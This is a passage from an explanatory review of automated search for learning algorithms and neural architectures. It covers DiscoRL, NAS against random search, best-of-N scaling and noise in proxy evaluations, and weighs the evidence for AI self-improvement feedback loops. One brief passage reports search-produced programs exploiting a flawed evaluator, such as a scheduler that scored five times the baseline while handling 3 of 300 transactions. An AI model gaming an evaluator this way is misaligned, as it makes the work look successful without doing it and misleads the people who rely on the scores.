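*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) took a more conservative approach. It learned a single function within a family of algorithms that includes PPO, a standard hand-designed method. The researchers then studied the learned function and wrote a new formula by hand based on it. This formula reached state-of-the-art results in simulated robot tasks.

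DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*) is the successor to the 2020 rule. Its agents output action probabilities along with extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A shared meta-network uses these outputs and the rewards to set targets for the agent to move towards. At first the targets are random. Software then calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjusts the network to increase them. Over many generations of agents, some of the extra predictions come to anticipate, for example, large rewards or how varied the agent's future choices will be.

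The researchers trained the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections outside that set, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the training set to make Disco103, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were in neither training set. They report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing methods on several challenging benchmarks, and that it improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied. It also worked for agents much larger than those used to discover it. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores.

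### How strong the case for DiscoRL is

DiscoRL is the best evidence in this group for the optimistic reading. The search could choose what agents predict, and the rule it found worked on unfamiliar games and improved with more experience. If this trend continued, more compute would keep producing better learning algorithms.

The developers released Disco103, so others can test it. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) compared it with DQN, a hand-designed method from 2015, on two control tasks and four Atari games. These are the average scores of five agents after 4 million steps, and higher is better.

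| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 lost on four of the six tasks, and its lead on Seaquest is small compared with the variation between agents. This isn't a fair test of the original claims, because DiscoRL's developers used up to 200 million steps, larger networks and screen images, whereas Gaspard's agents were small and read the console's memory. But all four Atari games were in Disco103's training set, so the poor result on Breakout suggests that how well the rule works depends on the kind of agent and the length of training, even for games it was trained on.

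Gaspard also used the same method to train a new rule on 16 games generated by random neural networks. The rule improved on its untrained starting point in every game tested, but stayed below DQN on all six tasks in the table. It learned from about 225 million steps of experience, compared with roughly 34 billion for the best version of Disco57.

DiscoRL did better in a test of adaptation. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), the experimenters reversed the controls partway through Breakout. Agents using DiscoRL finished with a score of 8.8, compared with 5.3 for PPO and 5.2 for A2C, both standard methods. But all of these tests involved single agents. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) points out that a teammate who is also learning keeps changing the situation an agent faces, a new challenge for a rule discovered in single-agent environments.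 In some tasks, such as flocking, learning together can also help guide such a rule.

These results support the limited optimistic claim that automated search can match or beat human designers under conditions like those it trained on. They provide less support for a feedback loop, because the meta-network learned through ordinary gradient calculations and never used its own rule, so a better DiscoRL did not make the next round of discovery more effective. Developers train language models with reinforcement learning, so a discovered rule could in principle improve systems that help with research, but these tests covered only games and simple control tasks.

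### Why some finds lasted

Lion's memory saving has lasted because it follows from the formula. Lion stores one average instead of AdamW's two, which takes half the space whatever the model or data. Its speed gain depended on the task and on how well the researchers had tuned AdamW, and it mostly disappeared on language models.

It also helps if people can understand and modify the parts of a method. They could reduce Lion's program to a few lines and retune its constants for new models, and they could turn a learned reinforcement learning rule into a formula. They could not do the same with VeLO when it failed on large models. Its developers could add weight decay, which kept a language model with 100 million parameters stable but did not fix the one with 8 billion. DiscoRL is about as opaque, so its future usefulness may depend on whether its training covered enough of the situations where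 people want to use it.

The compute needed for discovery fell more than anything else in this line of work. VeLO took about 650,000 times as many chip-hours to train as Celo2, although the chips differ and Celo2 still needs a learning rate from its user. A self-improving process would need savings like this because they reduce the compute needed for the next search. In this case, people found the savings by working out which parts of the job the network should not have to learn.

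## Neural architecture search compared with random search, and its decline after scaling

Neural architecture search looks for a better network by choosing its layers, the connections between them and the operation each layer performs. People usually still choose the training method. Researchers have tried this since at least the late 1980s (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023, *Neural Architecture Search*), but it drew little attention until Google ran a very large search in 2016. Later comparisons with random search suggested that much of the success came from the search space, the set of possible networks that people had chosen to search.

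### Three ways to search

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used the kind of controller that Bello and colleagues later applied to update rules. It described an image classifier one choice at a time: the size of each layer's filters, how many filters to use, and which earlier layers to connect to. Each candidate trained for 50 passes over CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on held-out photographs determined a reward R. The controller then changed its own weights in proportion to

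(R − b) × ∇ log P

where P is the probability it had given to that design, ∇ log P is the direction that makes the design likelier, and b is a running average of past scores. Better-than-average designs therefore became likelier and the others rarer. After 12,800 candidates and some further tuning, the best network had an error of 3.65%. A similar hand-designed network had 3.74%, though another version of it reached 3.46%.

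*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports that this search used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. The paper's own search needed about a tenth as many because it designed only a cell, a small block of layers, and stacked copies of it to make a full network. The resulting network, NASNet, reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, 1.2 percentage points above the best published human design.

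Evolution worked about as well. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used the cycle that AutoML-Zero later adopted, with a population of 100 networks. Each mutation rewired one connection in a cell or swapped one operation for another. Training 20,000 candidates took 450 processors about a week. The winner, AmoebaNet-A, set an ImageNet accuracy record of 83.9% after the researchers enlarged it.

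These searches trained every candidate from scratch and then discarded its weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which avoids this waste by treating all candidates as parts of one large network, so two candidates that use the same operation in the same place share its weights. The search alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller, and it took less than 16 hours on one processor. However, sharing makes the scores less reliable because it prevents any single candidate from reaching its best performance, as *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out.

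Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller as well. During a DARTS search, each connection applies every available operation at once and mixes the results:

output = p₁o₁(x) + p₂o₂(x) + …

Here the o's are the operations and the p's are positive shares that add up to 1. The shares can change smoothly, so the search can use gradients. It alternates between adjusting the shares to lower the error on held-out examples and adjusting the weights to lower the error on training examples. At the end it keeps the operations with the largest shares and trains the resulting network from scratch.

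| Search | Method | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Reinforcement learning | 22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning, cells only | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution, cells only | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning with shared weights | under 0.7 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | Gradients | 5 | 2.76% |

The first error is not comparable with the others because the later networks were trained with cutout, a training technique that hides part of each photograph. Without cutout, NASNet-A had an error of 3.41%, so the technique accounts for much of the apparent progress since 2016.

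In 2019, *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* reported a search that took 0.17 GPU-days. Reported compute had fallen more than 100,000-fold in three years, although processors had also become faster and some reports left out repeated runs.

### Comparisons with random search

Two of the large searches compared guided search fairly with random search. Zoph and colleagues gave reinforcement learning and random search the same number of candidates, and reinforcement learning's best network was more than one percentage point more accurate after a short training run. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each with the same training code. Evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search, and evolution found good networks sooner. Guided search therefore helps, but Zoph and colleagues found a smaller gap than in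 the 2016 search and took this as a sign that their search space was well constructed.

The papers that introduced methods needing less compute tested them less strictly. On CIFAR-10, the ENAS paper compared its method with one random network, and the DARTS paper compared its method with 24. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gave random search about as much compute as DARTS, in the same search space, and tried it in two forms. With early stopping, many random designs train briefly, the best quarter train four times as long, and so on. With shared weights, random designs take turns training one large network, and the search then uses that network to score thousands of random designs and picks the best.

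| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Perplexity on Penn Treebank (text) |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as published | 2.76% | 55.7 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |
| ENAS, as published | 2.89% | 56.3 |
| Random search, early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search, shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |

Random search with shared weights had the best result on text, but a second run with different random seeds gave 56.5, so luck probably played a part. The same method averaged 2.92% error on images over six runs. DARTS seems to keep a lead of perhaps 0.1 percentage points on images, while ENAS has no clear advantage over random search. Li and Talwalkar checked 12 recent papers on architecture search and found that none supplied everything needed to repeat its results exactly.

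*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) tested eight methods on five image collections. For each method, it compared eight networks the method had found with eight drawn at random from the same search space, all trained with the same procedure. This is an easier test than Li and Talwalkar's, because the method only has to beat the average random network, not the best of several hundred. Even so, the random networks were more accurate on average in 13 of the 40 comparisons. Only one method, PDARTS, beat its random networks on all five collections, by between 0.2% and 1.2%.

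The training procedure affected accuracy more than the search method did. Yang and colleagues trained eight random designs from the DARTS space, first with a plain procedure and then with every popular training technique added. The added techniques raised accuracy by more than three percentage points, while the best search method beat random designs by only 0.69 points on the same photographs. With all the techniques, the best of the eight random designs came within 0.25 points of the record.

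### Search spaces full of good designs

Suppose that a fraction p of the designs in a search space are good. The chance that n random draws include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Li and Talwalkar's random search with early stopping tried more than 300 designs on the text task. If one design in a hundred is good, 300 random draws would include at least one good design 95% of the time. If good designs are as rare as they were in AutoML-Zero's easiest task, about one in 10^7, the chance falls to 0.003%. This is why evolution could far outperform random search in AutoML-Zero but barely improve on it in neural architecture search.

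Search also helps only if the designs differ enough in accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space. Their accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56% and averaged 97.03%, so the best was only about half a percentage point above the average. Retraining designs with a different random seed changed their accuracy by 0.13 points on average and ranked them quite differently. A search method can therefore gain little in this space, and noise from the random seed hides part of that gain.

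Human design choices made the search space this good. Zoph and colleagues chose NASNet's operations because they were common in existing networks, and took the idea of stacking repeated cells from successful hand-designed networks. When Yang and colleagues replaced the usual operations with deliberately inefficient ones, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points, which suggests that the hand-designed arrangement of cells accounts for most of the accuracy. White and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a narrow space built from good parts makes search easy but leaves less chance of finding anything truly new.

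### Transformer modifications in a common codebase

Architecture search also produced a language model, the Evolved Transformer (2019). The evolutionary search started with copies of the Transformer, as the search behind Primer later did. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) included the Evolved Transformer in a test of more than 40 modifications, most designed by people. The researchers rebuilt each one in the same codebase at about 220 million parameters, with a few exceptions, and generally kept the training settings fixed. The table compares the Evolved Transformer with the original Transformer and with SwiGLU, a hand-designed change in which one part of a layer's output multiplies another.

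| Measure | Original | Evolved Transformer | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss (lower is better) | 1.838 | 1.863 | 1.789 |
| Language understanding | 71.66 | 73.67 | 76.00 |
| Summarization | 17.78 | 10.76 | 18.20 |
| Question answering | 23.02 | 24.07 | 24.34 |
| Translation | 26.62 | 26.58 | 27.02 |
| Training steps per second | 3.50 | 3.09 | 3.53 |

The Evolved Transformer did better on two tasks and much worse on summarization, and it trained more slowly. SwiGLU was better on every measure. Nearly all of SwiGLU's gain came from its multiplication rather than from Swish, its activation function, which an automated search found in 2017. A version with a hand-designed activation function reached a loss of 1.792, and a version with none reached 1.798.

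Most of the human modifications failed too. Most of those that helped were minor changes, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase that Narang and colleagues were using. They contacted the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the new implementations were correct. The fixed settings may have hurt some methods, but one disappointing design did not match the original in any of the 25 configurations the researchers tried. They concluded that modifications often do not carry over to other code and tasks.

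*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer modifications and larger models. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two modifications beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of comparisons, and one of them failed to train at 3 billion. Primer's squared response function was among the more promising, raising the average score on 12 benchmarks from 48.3% to 48.8%, but its improvement was not significant after the correction.

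### What declined after 2020

The number of papers on architecture search did not fall at first. White and colleagues count more than 1,000 between 2020 and their survey. Architecture search lost importance mainly in the design of the largest models. Published designs such as Meta's Llama models keep the Transformer's basic layout and add changes that people devised. Zhao and colleagues still used a Llama-style model as their baseline in 2026. The companies with the strongest closed models publish little about their architectures, so they may use search privately.

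*Rethink the Future of AutoML*, an undated blog post by a practitioner, places the field's golden age around 2018, when networks found by automated search, such as MobileNet-V3, were in practical use. It describes how Transformers spread from text to images and made network design more uniform. A mature Transformer usually has a fixed layout with few settings to choose, which leaves fewer options for a method designed to search over arrangements of layers.

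### Why it declined

Scaling offered larger gains than architecture search. Networks built from the same NASNet cell scored 74.0% on ImageNet at the smallest size and 82.7% at the largest, a gain of 8.7 percentage points for about 42 times as much computation per image. The cell's lead over the best published human design was 3.1 points at the small size and 1.2 at the large one, so the search helped least in the big networks that companies increasingly wanted.

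Search had not simply run out of improvements to find, although the many failed modifications fit a possibility that Narang and colleagues mention, that the original Transformer was "near-perfect". People were still finding useful changes. SwiGLU improved the Transformer with a very small change. The Switch Transformer, which sends each word through only part of a much larger network, had the lowest loss in Narang and colleagues' comparison, 1.758, with nearly the same computation per step as the original. In 2021, "Primer" also reported a large reduction in training compute from search.

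The compute needed for trials is a more serious obstacle. Zhao and colleagues trained each 3-billion-parameter model on two machines for about three days, or roughly 48 processor-days. Training 12,800 candidates of that size, as many as Zoph and Le tested, would take about 614,000 processor-days, or two months on 10,000 processors. The largest AI companies could run this search, but 3 billion parameters is small by their standards. The results would also be noisy. The best modification at 1.2 billion parameters gained 0.9 percentage points, while the baseline's score had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points across random seeds, so researchers would have to train many candidates more than once to distinguish real improvements from chance.

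Compute cannot fully explain the decline, because ENAS and DARTS had already greatly reduced the compute that search needed, and the search that produced Primer used small models. It seems most likely that the causes combined. Once a standard architecture worked almost everywhere, a search could find only small improvements, which were hard to measure on large models, while using the same processors to train a bigger model could produce a dependable gain. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against each other.

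### The move to efficiency

Some researchers turned to making models smaller and faster, where search had already done well. Google built EfficientNet, a 2019 family of image classifiers, by taking a small network found by search and increasing its depth, width and image size together. The family became very widely used, and a book from the publisher Packt presents it as the example of what architecture search has done for image models. *GPUNet* (2022) searched for image classifiers that run in under two milliseconds on a particular NVIDIA processor. *Elastic Architecture Search for Efficient Language Models* (Wang, 2025) searched for compact language models, and *PhaseNAS* (Kong, Shan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to propose object detectors that were more accurate and needed fewer resources.

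Search suits this work because a program can measure a network's speed on the target chip in moments, without a proxy task. Each new chip or memory limit also creates a new problem that few people would want to solve by hand.

Two NVIDIA projects have extended the approach to large language models by starting from a trained one. Puzzle (2024) trained several more efficient replacements for each layer of a Llama model to imitate the original, then calculated which combination would best fit a given chip's limits. It reduced a model with 70 billion parameters to 51 billion and roughly doubled its speed, with little loss of accuracy. Jet-Nemotron (2025) used a method called PostNAS, which keeps part of a trained model fixed and searches over its attention layers, where the model relates words to one another. The search identifies which layers need full attention, whose computation grows quickly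 with text length, and which can use a more efficient kind.

Starting from a trained model avoids most of the compute that made large-scale search impractical, so this revival may last. It could also contribute to a feedback loop, since a faster language model can do more research on the same processors. But each project compressed a model that people had already designed and trained at full scale, and a given model can be compressed only so far.

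### Implications for self-improvement

Architecture search provides a rough test of whether reducing the compute per trial makes a search self-reinforcing. Between 2016 and 2019 the compute for a search fell more than 100,000-fold. The low-compute searches did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 than NASNet and AmoebaNet, though they should have found much better networks if a shortage of trials had been the main limit. The test is imperfect because researchers mostly used the reduction to run smaller searches, and shared weights made the scores less accurate. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that less compute per trial is enough to drive such a loop, at least in a space already full of good designs. People, rather than the searches themselves, also devised the methods that reduced the compute, as they did with learned optimizers.

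Google's researchers could have made the search more directly recursive by rebuilding its controller with a component it had found, but nobody seems to have tried. In 2016 Zoph and Le also searched for a recurrent cell, the core of a network that reads text one word at a time, and found one that beat the LSTM, the standard human design. Their controller was itself an LSTM, and so were the controllers for NASNet and ENAS. A better controller would probably have helped little, as in the 2017 search for update rules.

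The decline is weaker evidence about AI systems that do research, because none of these searches could go beyond its predefined search space. While they were refining recurrent cells, people invented the Transformer, which has no recurrence and so was outside those search spaces. An AI researcher that can invent new kinds of architecture would be searching where good designs are rare and random search is hopeless, so the earlier ties with random search are little evidence of how well it would do. But it would have the same difficulty evaluating designs, because it would still have to train large models, often more than once, to learn whether a new design works at scale.

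## What additional compute buys in algorithm search

Architecture search came to need far less compute between 2016 and 2019, but it didn't find much better networks. This pattern may be specific to search spaces with many good designs, or it may reflect how extra trials usually affect search results. A simple statistical model gives a baseline for judging the measurements.

### The best of N candidates

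Suppose a search draws N candidates at random and keeps the best, and that the candidates' gains are independent and normally distributed. The expected gain of the best candidate, in standard deviations above the average, then grows roughly as √(2 ln N). This formula slightly overestimates the gain at these sizes, so the table gives more exact values.

| Candidates | Expected gain of the best | Added by the last tenfold increase |
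|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 0.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.48 |

Going from a thousand trials to a million takes a thousand times the compute and raises the gain by half. This is discouraging for a feedback loop that works by reducing the compute per trial. If a search found a method that halved it, the next search could test 2,000 candidates instead of 1,000 with the same compute, but its best candidate would be only about 0.2 standard deviations better.

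In this model, improving the proposer helps much more than adding trials. If the average candidate improves by one standard deviation, so does the best. To get the same improvement from extra trials, a search that starts with a thousand would need about 50 times as many, and one that starts with a million would need about 250 times as many. Variety matters too, because the best candidate's gain is the average gain plus the number in the table times the spread. A proposer whose ideas are slightly worse on average but more varied can produce a better best candidate if the search tests enough of them.

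### Heavy tails and stepping stones

Gains may have a heavier tail than a bell curve, with the chance of a gain above x falling only as 1/x^a for some constant a. The best of N candidates then has a gain of roughly N^(1/a), the level that about one candidate in N exceeds. With a = 2, going from a thousand trials to a million multiplies the best gain by about 32. Gains can also have a ceiling, in which case extra trials soon add almost nothing. The DARTS search space looks closer to this case, since random networks in it all scored about equally well.

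The assumption of independence also fails when later candidates build on earlier ones. If an algorithm needs four changes, and a random edit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the next change correctly, drawing complete programs at random would take about a trillion trials. A search that keeps each useful change would take about 4,000, provided the score rises after each one.

Progress is then proportional to the number of trials, as long as useful changes stay equally common. If each useful change is ten times rarer than the last, it takes ten times as many trials to find, and progress becomes logarithmic again, as in Yudkowsky's "fizzle".

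### AutoML-Zero at three scales

Real and colleagues ran a simplified version of AutoML-Zero with different numbers of processes, each on one processor core. They compared basic evolution with a version that included all four of their upgrades.

| Processes | Accuracy, basic | Accuracy, upgraded | Upgraded runs that beat a plain neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.0% | 70.5% | 0% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 71.4% | 10% |
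| 1,000 | 70.3% | 73.8% | 53% |

For the upgraded search, the first tenfold increase in compute added 0.9 percentage points and the next added 2.4. Independent draws from a bell curve cannot explain these growing returns, but a search that builds on intermediate discoveries can. A linear model scored 70.2% in a closely related experiment, so the small searches probably stalled at linear models while the larger ones found neural networks more often. However, the comparison covers only three search sizes, and the search could use only the operations that a neural network needs. Returns would presumably have shrunk once most runs had found a neural network.

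Basic evolution gained almost nothing from a hundred times as much compute. In a related experiment, the full method reached 69.3% with 10 processes and the basic method reached 69.1% with 100, so improving the search method helped about as much as using ten times the compute. Stepping stones, the intermediate solutions that later ones build on, also explain why evolution's lead over random search grew as tasks got harder.

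### Language models as proposers

Language models have greatly reduced the number of trials. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison in which FunSearch needed millions of samples from small language models, while thousands were enough for its successor, AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve also had richer prompts and longer evaluations, so the reduction isn't due to the stronger models alone.

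Georgiev and colleagues tested the effect of the model more directly. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but its price per token was 15 to 30 times lower. Running the cheap model many times was the most economical way to beat the best published result, and cost a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Extra trials can make up for a weaker model only if it can write the solution at all. Using both models sometimes beat using only expensive ones, which the researchers attribute to added variety.

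*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) describes a search much closer to AI research. Language models proposed changes to the code that trains a small language model, 80 ideas per round for ten rounds, and saw the results of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better recipes until near the end, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. The best recipe cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may keep finding improvements for longer.

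Si and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose better ideas. Its average idea improved, but its best idea did not, because the model settled on a few simple changes. This corresponds to a smaller spread in the best-of-N model.

### Gains per token

Researchers usually compare these searches by number of candidates, which hides large differences in compute. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. Each candidate took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because the prompt included earlier programs, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for a program written from the task description alone.

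With the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the same geometry problem, where improving a good program kept raising the score. Independent sampling had mostly levelled off by the end. The last doubling of compute improved its best score by 3.6% on one task and by 1.4% or less on the others. Evolution was still improving, so its eventual lead may be larger.

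Extra trials also give a search more chances to exploit a flawed evaluator. One scheduling program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions but scored five times the baseline, a result that could be mistaken for a heavy tail. After Oved and colleagues removed such programs, evolution's lead on that task fell to between 2% and 4%.

*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods on 40 programming-contest problems, giving each method 600,000 tokens per problem, about four dollars' worth. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, a version of the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve tested about 27 programs per problem and best-of-N tested 96. Repeatedly revising one program at a time, with fresh starts, tested 54 and scored well above both. Revision builds on earlier programs without filling every prompt with them. The paper's own method, FlashEvolve, adds rules for returning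 to the best program and for restarting, but these brought no clear further gain.

The choice of model often mattered more than the choice of search. These are average scores on the contest's performance scale, as the researchers' own software judged them:

| Search | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1431 | 1578 | 1843 |
| Revision with fresh starts | 1608 | 1656 | 1868 |
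| FlashEvolve | 1664 | 1635 | 1874 |

Best-of-N with Gemini beat every search with Claude. With Claude, switching from ShinkaEvolve to revision gained 162 points, while doubling ShinkaEvolve's tokens gained 54. Gemini and Claude ran in separate batches and differ in price, so small gaps between their scores mean little. Still, better proposals helped most, a better search method came second, and more of the same search helped least, which agrees with the best-of-N model.

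### Proposing and evaluating

The compute used by a search is the number of candidates multiplied by the compute needed to propose and evaluate each one. AutoML-Zero proposed candidates through random edits, which took almost no compute, so nearly all of its compute went into evaluation. Proposing candidates with a language model takes much more compute. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve run that tested about 6,400 programs and used about 850 million tokens. At list prices, those tokens cost roughly $5,400, or 84 cents per candidate.

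Evaluation again uses most of the compute when each candidate is a new way to train a model. In Si and colleagues' search, testing 800 ideas on a tiny language model, at 25 minutes each, would take about 330 hours of training.

*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured how agents divide their tokens when they improve their own skills or their harness, the code that controls a language model's tools, memory and checks. The model's weights stayed fixed. In the three methods tested, verification used 74.8%, 78.1% and 93.6% of the self-improvement tokens, because it meant rerunning the agent on earlier tasks to see whether a change had helped. All three methods used more tokens on self-improvement than on their tasks. A simple alternative that kept a short note of lessons from failures, with no verification, was at least as accurate and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens overall.

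These percentages may not apply to searches for training methods. One of the three methods also had to rescore its old skills repeatedly because Zhang and colleagues had adapted it to a changing stream of tasks. But shares this high would severely limit the benefit of generating proposals more efficiently. If verification takes 74.8% of the budget, proposals that required no resources would allow about a third more candidates, and at 93.6% they would allow only 7% more. Better proposals are not subject to this limit because fewer candidates need testing.

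### The Evolved Transformer's emissions

Outsiders can easily misjudge the resources a search uses. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated that the search behind the Evolved Transformer would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent on ordinary graphics processors, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car, including fuel. They estimated that it would cost $0.9 million to $3.2 million in cloud computing, for a gain of 0.1 BLEU in translation.

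Two years later, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) corrected the estimate. The search's designers helped write the paper, and they knew that the search had used a proxy task. The estimate had assumed a full-size Transformer, but the search trained a smaller one and processed an eighth as much data per step. Correcting this reduced the figure to 15.2 tonnes. Accounting for Google's actual chips and data centre reduced it to 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original estimate.

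Strubell and colleagues also published an almost exactly correct estimate of 32,623 hours for the search on one of Google's TPU chips, which they priced at $44,000 to $147,000. Patterson and colleagues report that it ran on 200 chips for 6.8 days, or 32,640 chip-hours. The mistake was in the conversion to graphics processors. Popular accounts then made a second mistake by counting the search as part of training a single model, when it happens once and many models can use the result.

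One of those models was Meena, a Google chatbot. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the Evolved Transformer saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions in training Meena, 15 times the search's emissions. If the saving was 25%, as they measured for translation, it would be about 32 tonnes, still ten times the search's emissions.

How much the search saved depends on how well the design transfers to other codebases. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) credits the Evolved Transformer with about 1.3 times the original's speed at equal quality. But Narang and colleagues found no such advantage when they rebuilt it in their own codebase, and the search saved nothing for anyone who got similar results.

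### When a search pays for itself

A search saves compute overall if

C < s × T

where C is the compute the search uses, s is the fraction of training compute that its result saves, and T is the compute that all later training runs would otherwise need. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. If later runs would need 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a 1% saving justifies a search of up to 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

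That budget is large by the standards of published research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so this budget would cover them 12,500 times. The Evolved Transformer search used 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP. To recover that compute, it needed to reduce the training compute of a model of Meena's size by 2.6%, but it would need to reduce that of a 5 × 10^25 FLOP training run by only 0.006%.

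The calculation has to include failed searches and the compute needed to confirm a result. If only one search in five finds something that works at full scale, the justified compute budget for each search falls to a fifth. A single test run at a tenth of the final scale would use 5 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times what a 1% saving on the final run would recover. Small gains therefore save compute overall only if researchers can confirm them in small experiments or use them in many later runs.

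Larger training budgets make search more worthwhile, even if its returns diminish. Suppose every tenfold increase in search compute saves another 1% of training compute. It is then best to keep searching until one more FLOP of search saves only one FLOP of training, which happens when search compute is about 0.4% of training compute. If training compute grows tenfold, the best amount of search compute also grows tenfold, and the saving rises by one percentage point.

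This growth would not be a feedback loop, because the larger search budget comes from a larger training budget, which depends mostly on money and chips. The search itself contributes little, since a 1% saving frees enough compute for only about 1% more trials.

A larger compute budget also allows more trials only if the compute per trial grows more slowly than the budget. Barnett studied 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models, and found that the compute used to develop each new one grew about 2.5-fold per year, leaving out those that needed almost none. Some of this growth probably happened because researchers had more hardware, and the figures exclude unpublished failures. But if trials have to grow in step with the models they are meant to improve, a tenfold larger budget allows no additional trials when the models also use ten times the compute.

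## Why gains on small test tasks often fail to carry over

An algorithm that wins a search on small proxy tasks often does worse on the task people care about. It can win by luck, because scores are noisy, or by fitting the search tasks too closely. It can also be the best choice for a small model but not for a large one, or exploit a flaw in the evaluator. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, repeating a test averages out luck, but a flawed evaluator will usually give the same wrong score again.

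### Selection on noise

Suppose that the candidates' true gains average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that each test adds random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24 points. In the best-of-N model, the top score among a thousand candidates is about 3.24 standard deviations above average, so the winner looks about 7.2 points better. Its expected true gain is much smaller:

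expected true gain = score × σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_n²)

Here σ_t is the standard deviation of the true gains and σ_n that of the noise. The fraction is 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth, so on average the winner is only about 1.4 points better.

Testing each candidate k times and averaging the scores divides σ_n² by k. This leaves less compute for new candidates but can still be worthwhile. The table shows three ways to use 1,000 tests.

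| Plan | Winner's apparent gain | Winner's true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates, one test each | 7.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 250 candidates, four tests each | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 800 candidates, one test each, then ten more for the top 20 | 3.1 points | 2.4 points |

The last plan does best because it repeats tests only for candidates that might win. The apparent gain is still too high because the search picked the winner partly for lucky results in those same tests. Testing the winner again after choosing it gives an unbiased estimate.

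Noise this large is common in architecture search. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 random networks twice with different random seeds, about a quarter of the pairs of networks swapped places in the ranking. This gave a Kendall's tau of only 0.48. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The problem also affects ordinary tuning of training settings. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed a large body of benchmark data and found that in about 10% of cases the chosen settings did worse on new data than the default or the first settings tried.

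People can easily mistake noise for overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran language-model agents on 30 machine-learning competitions and ranked the results against human entrants. When the agents scored their own programs, using data splits that could change from one program to the next, their average percentile rank was 56.8% after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. Earlier researchers had seen scores stall or fall like this and blamed overfitting.

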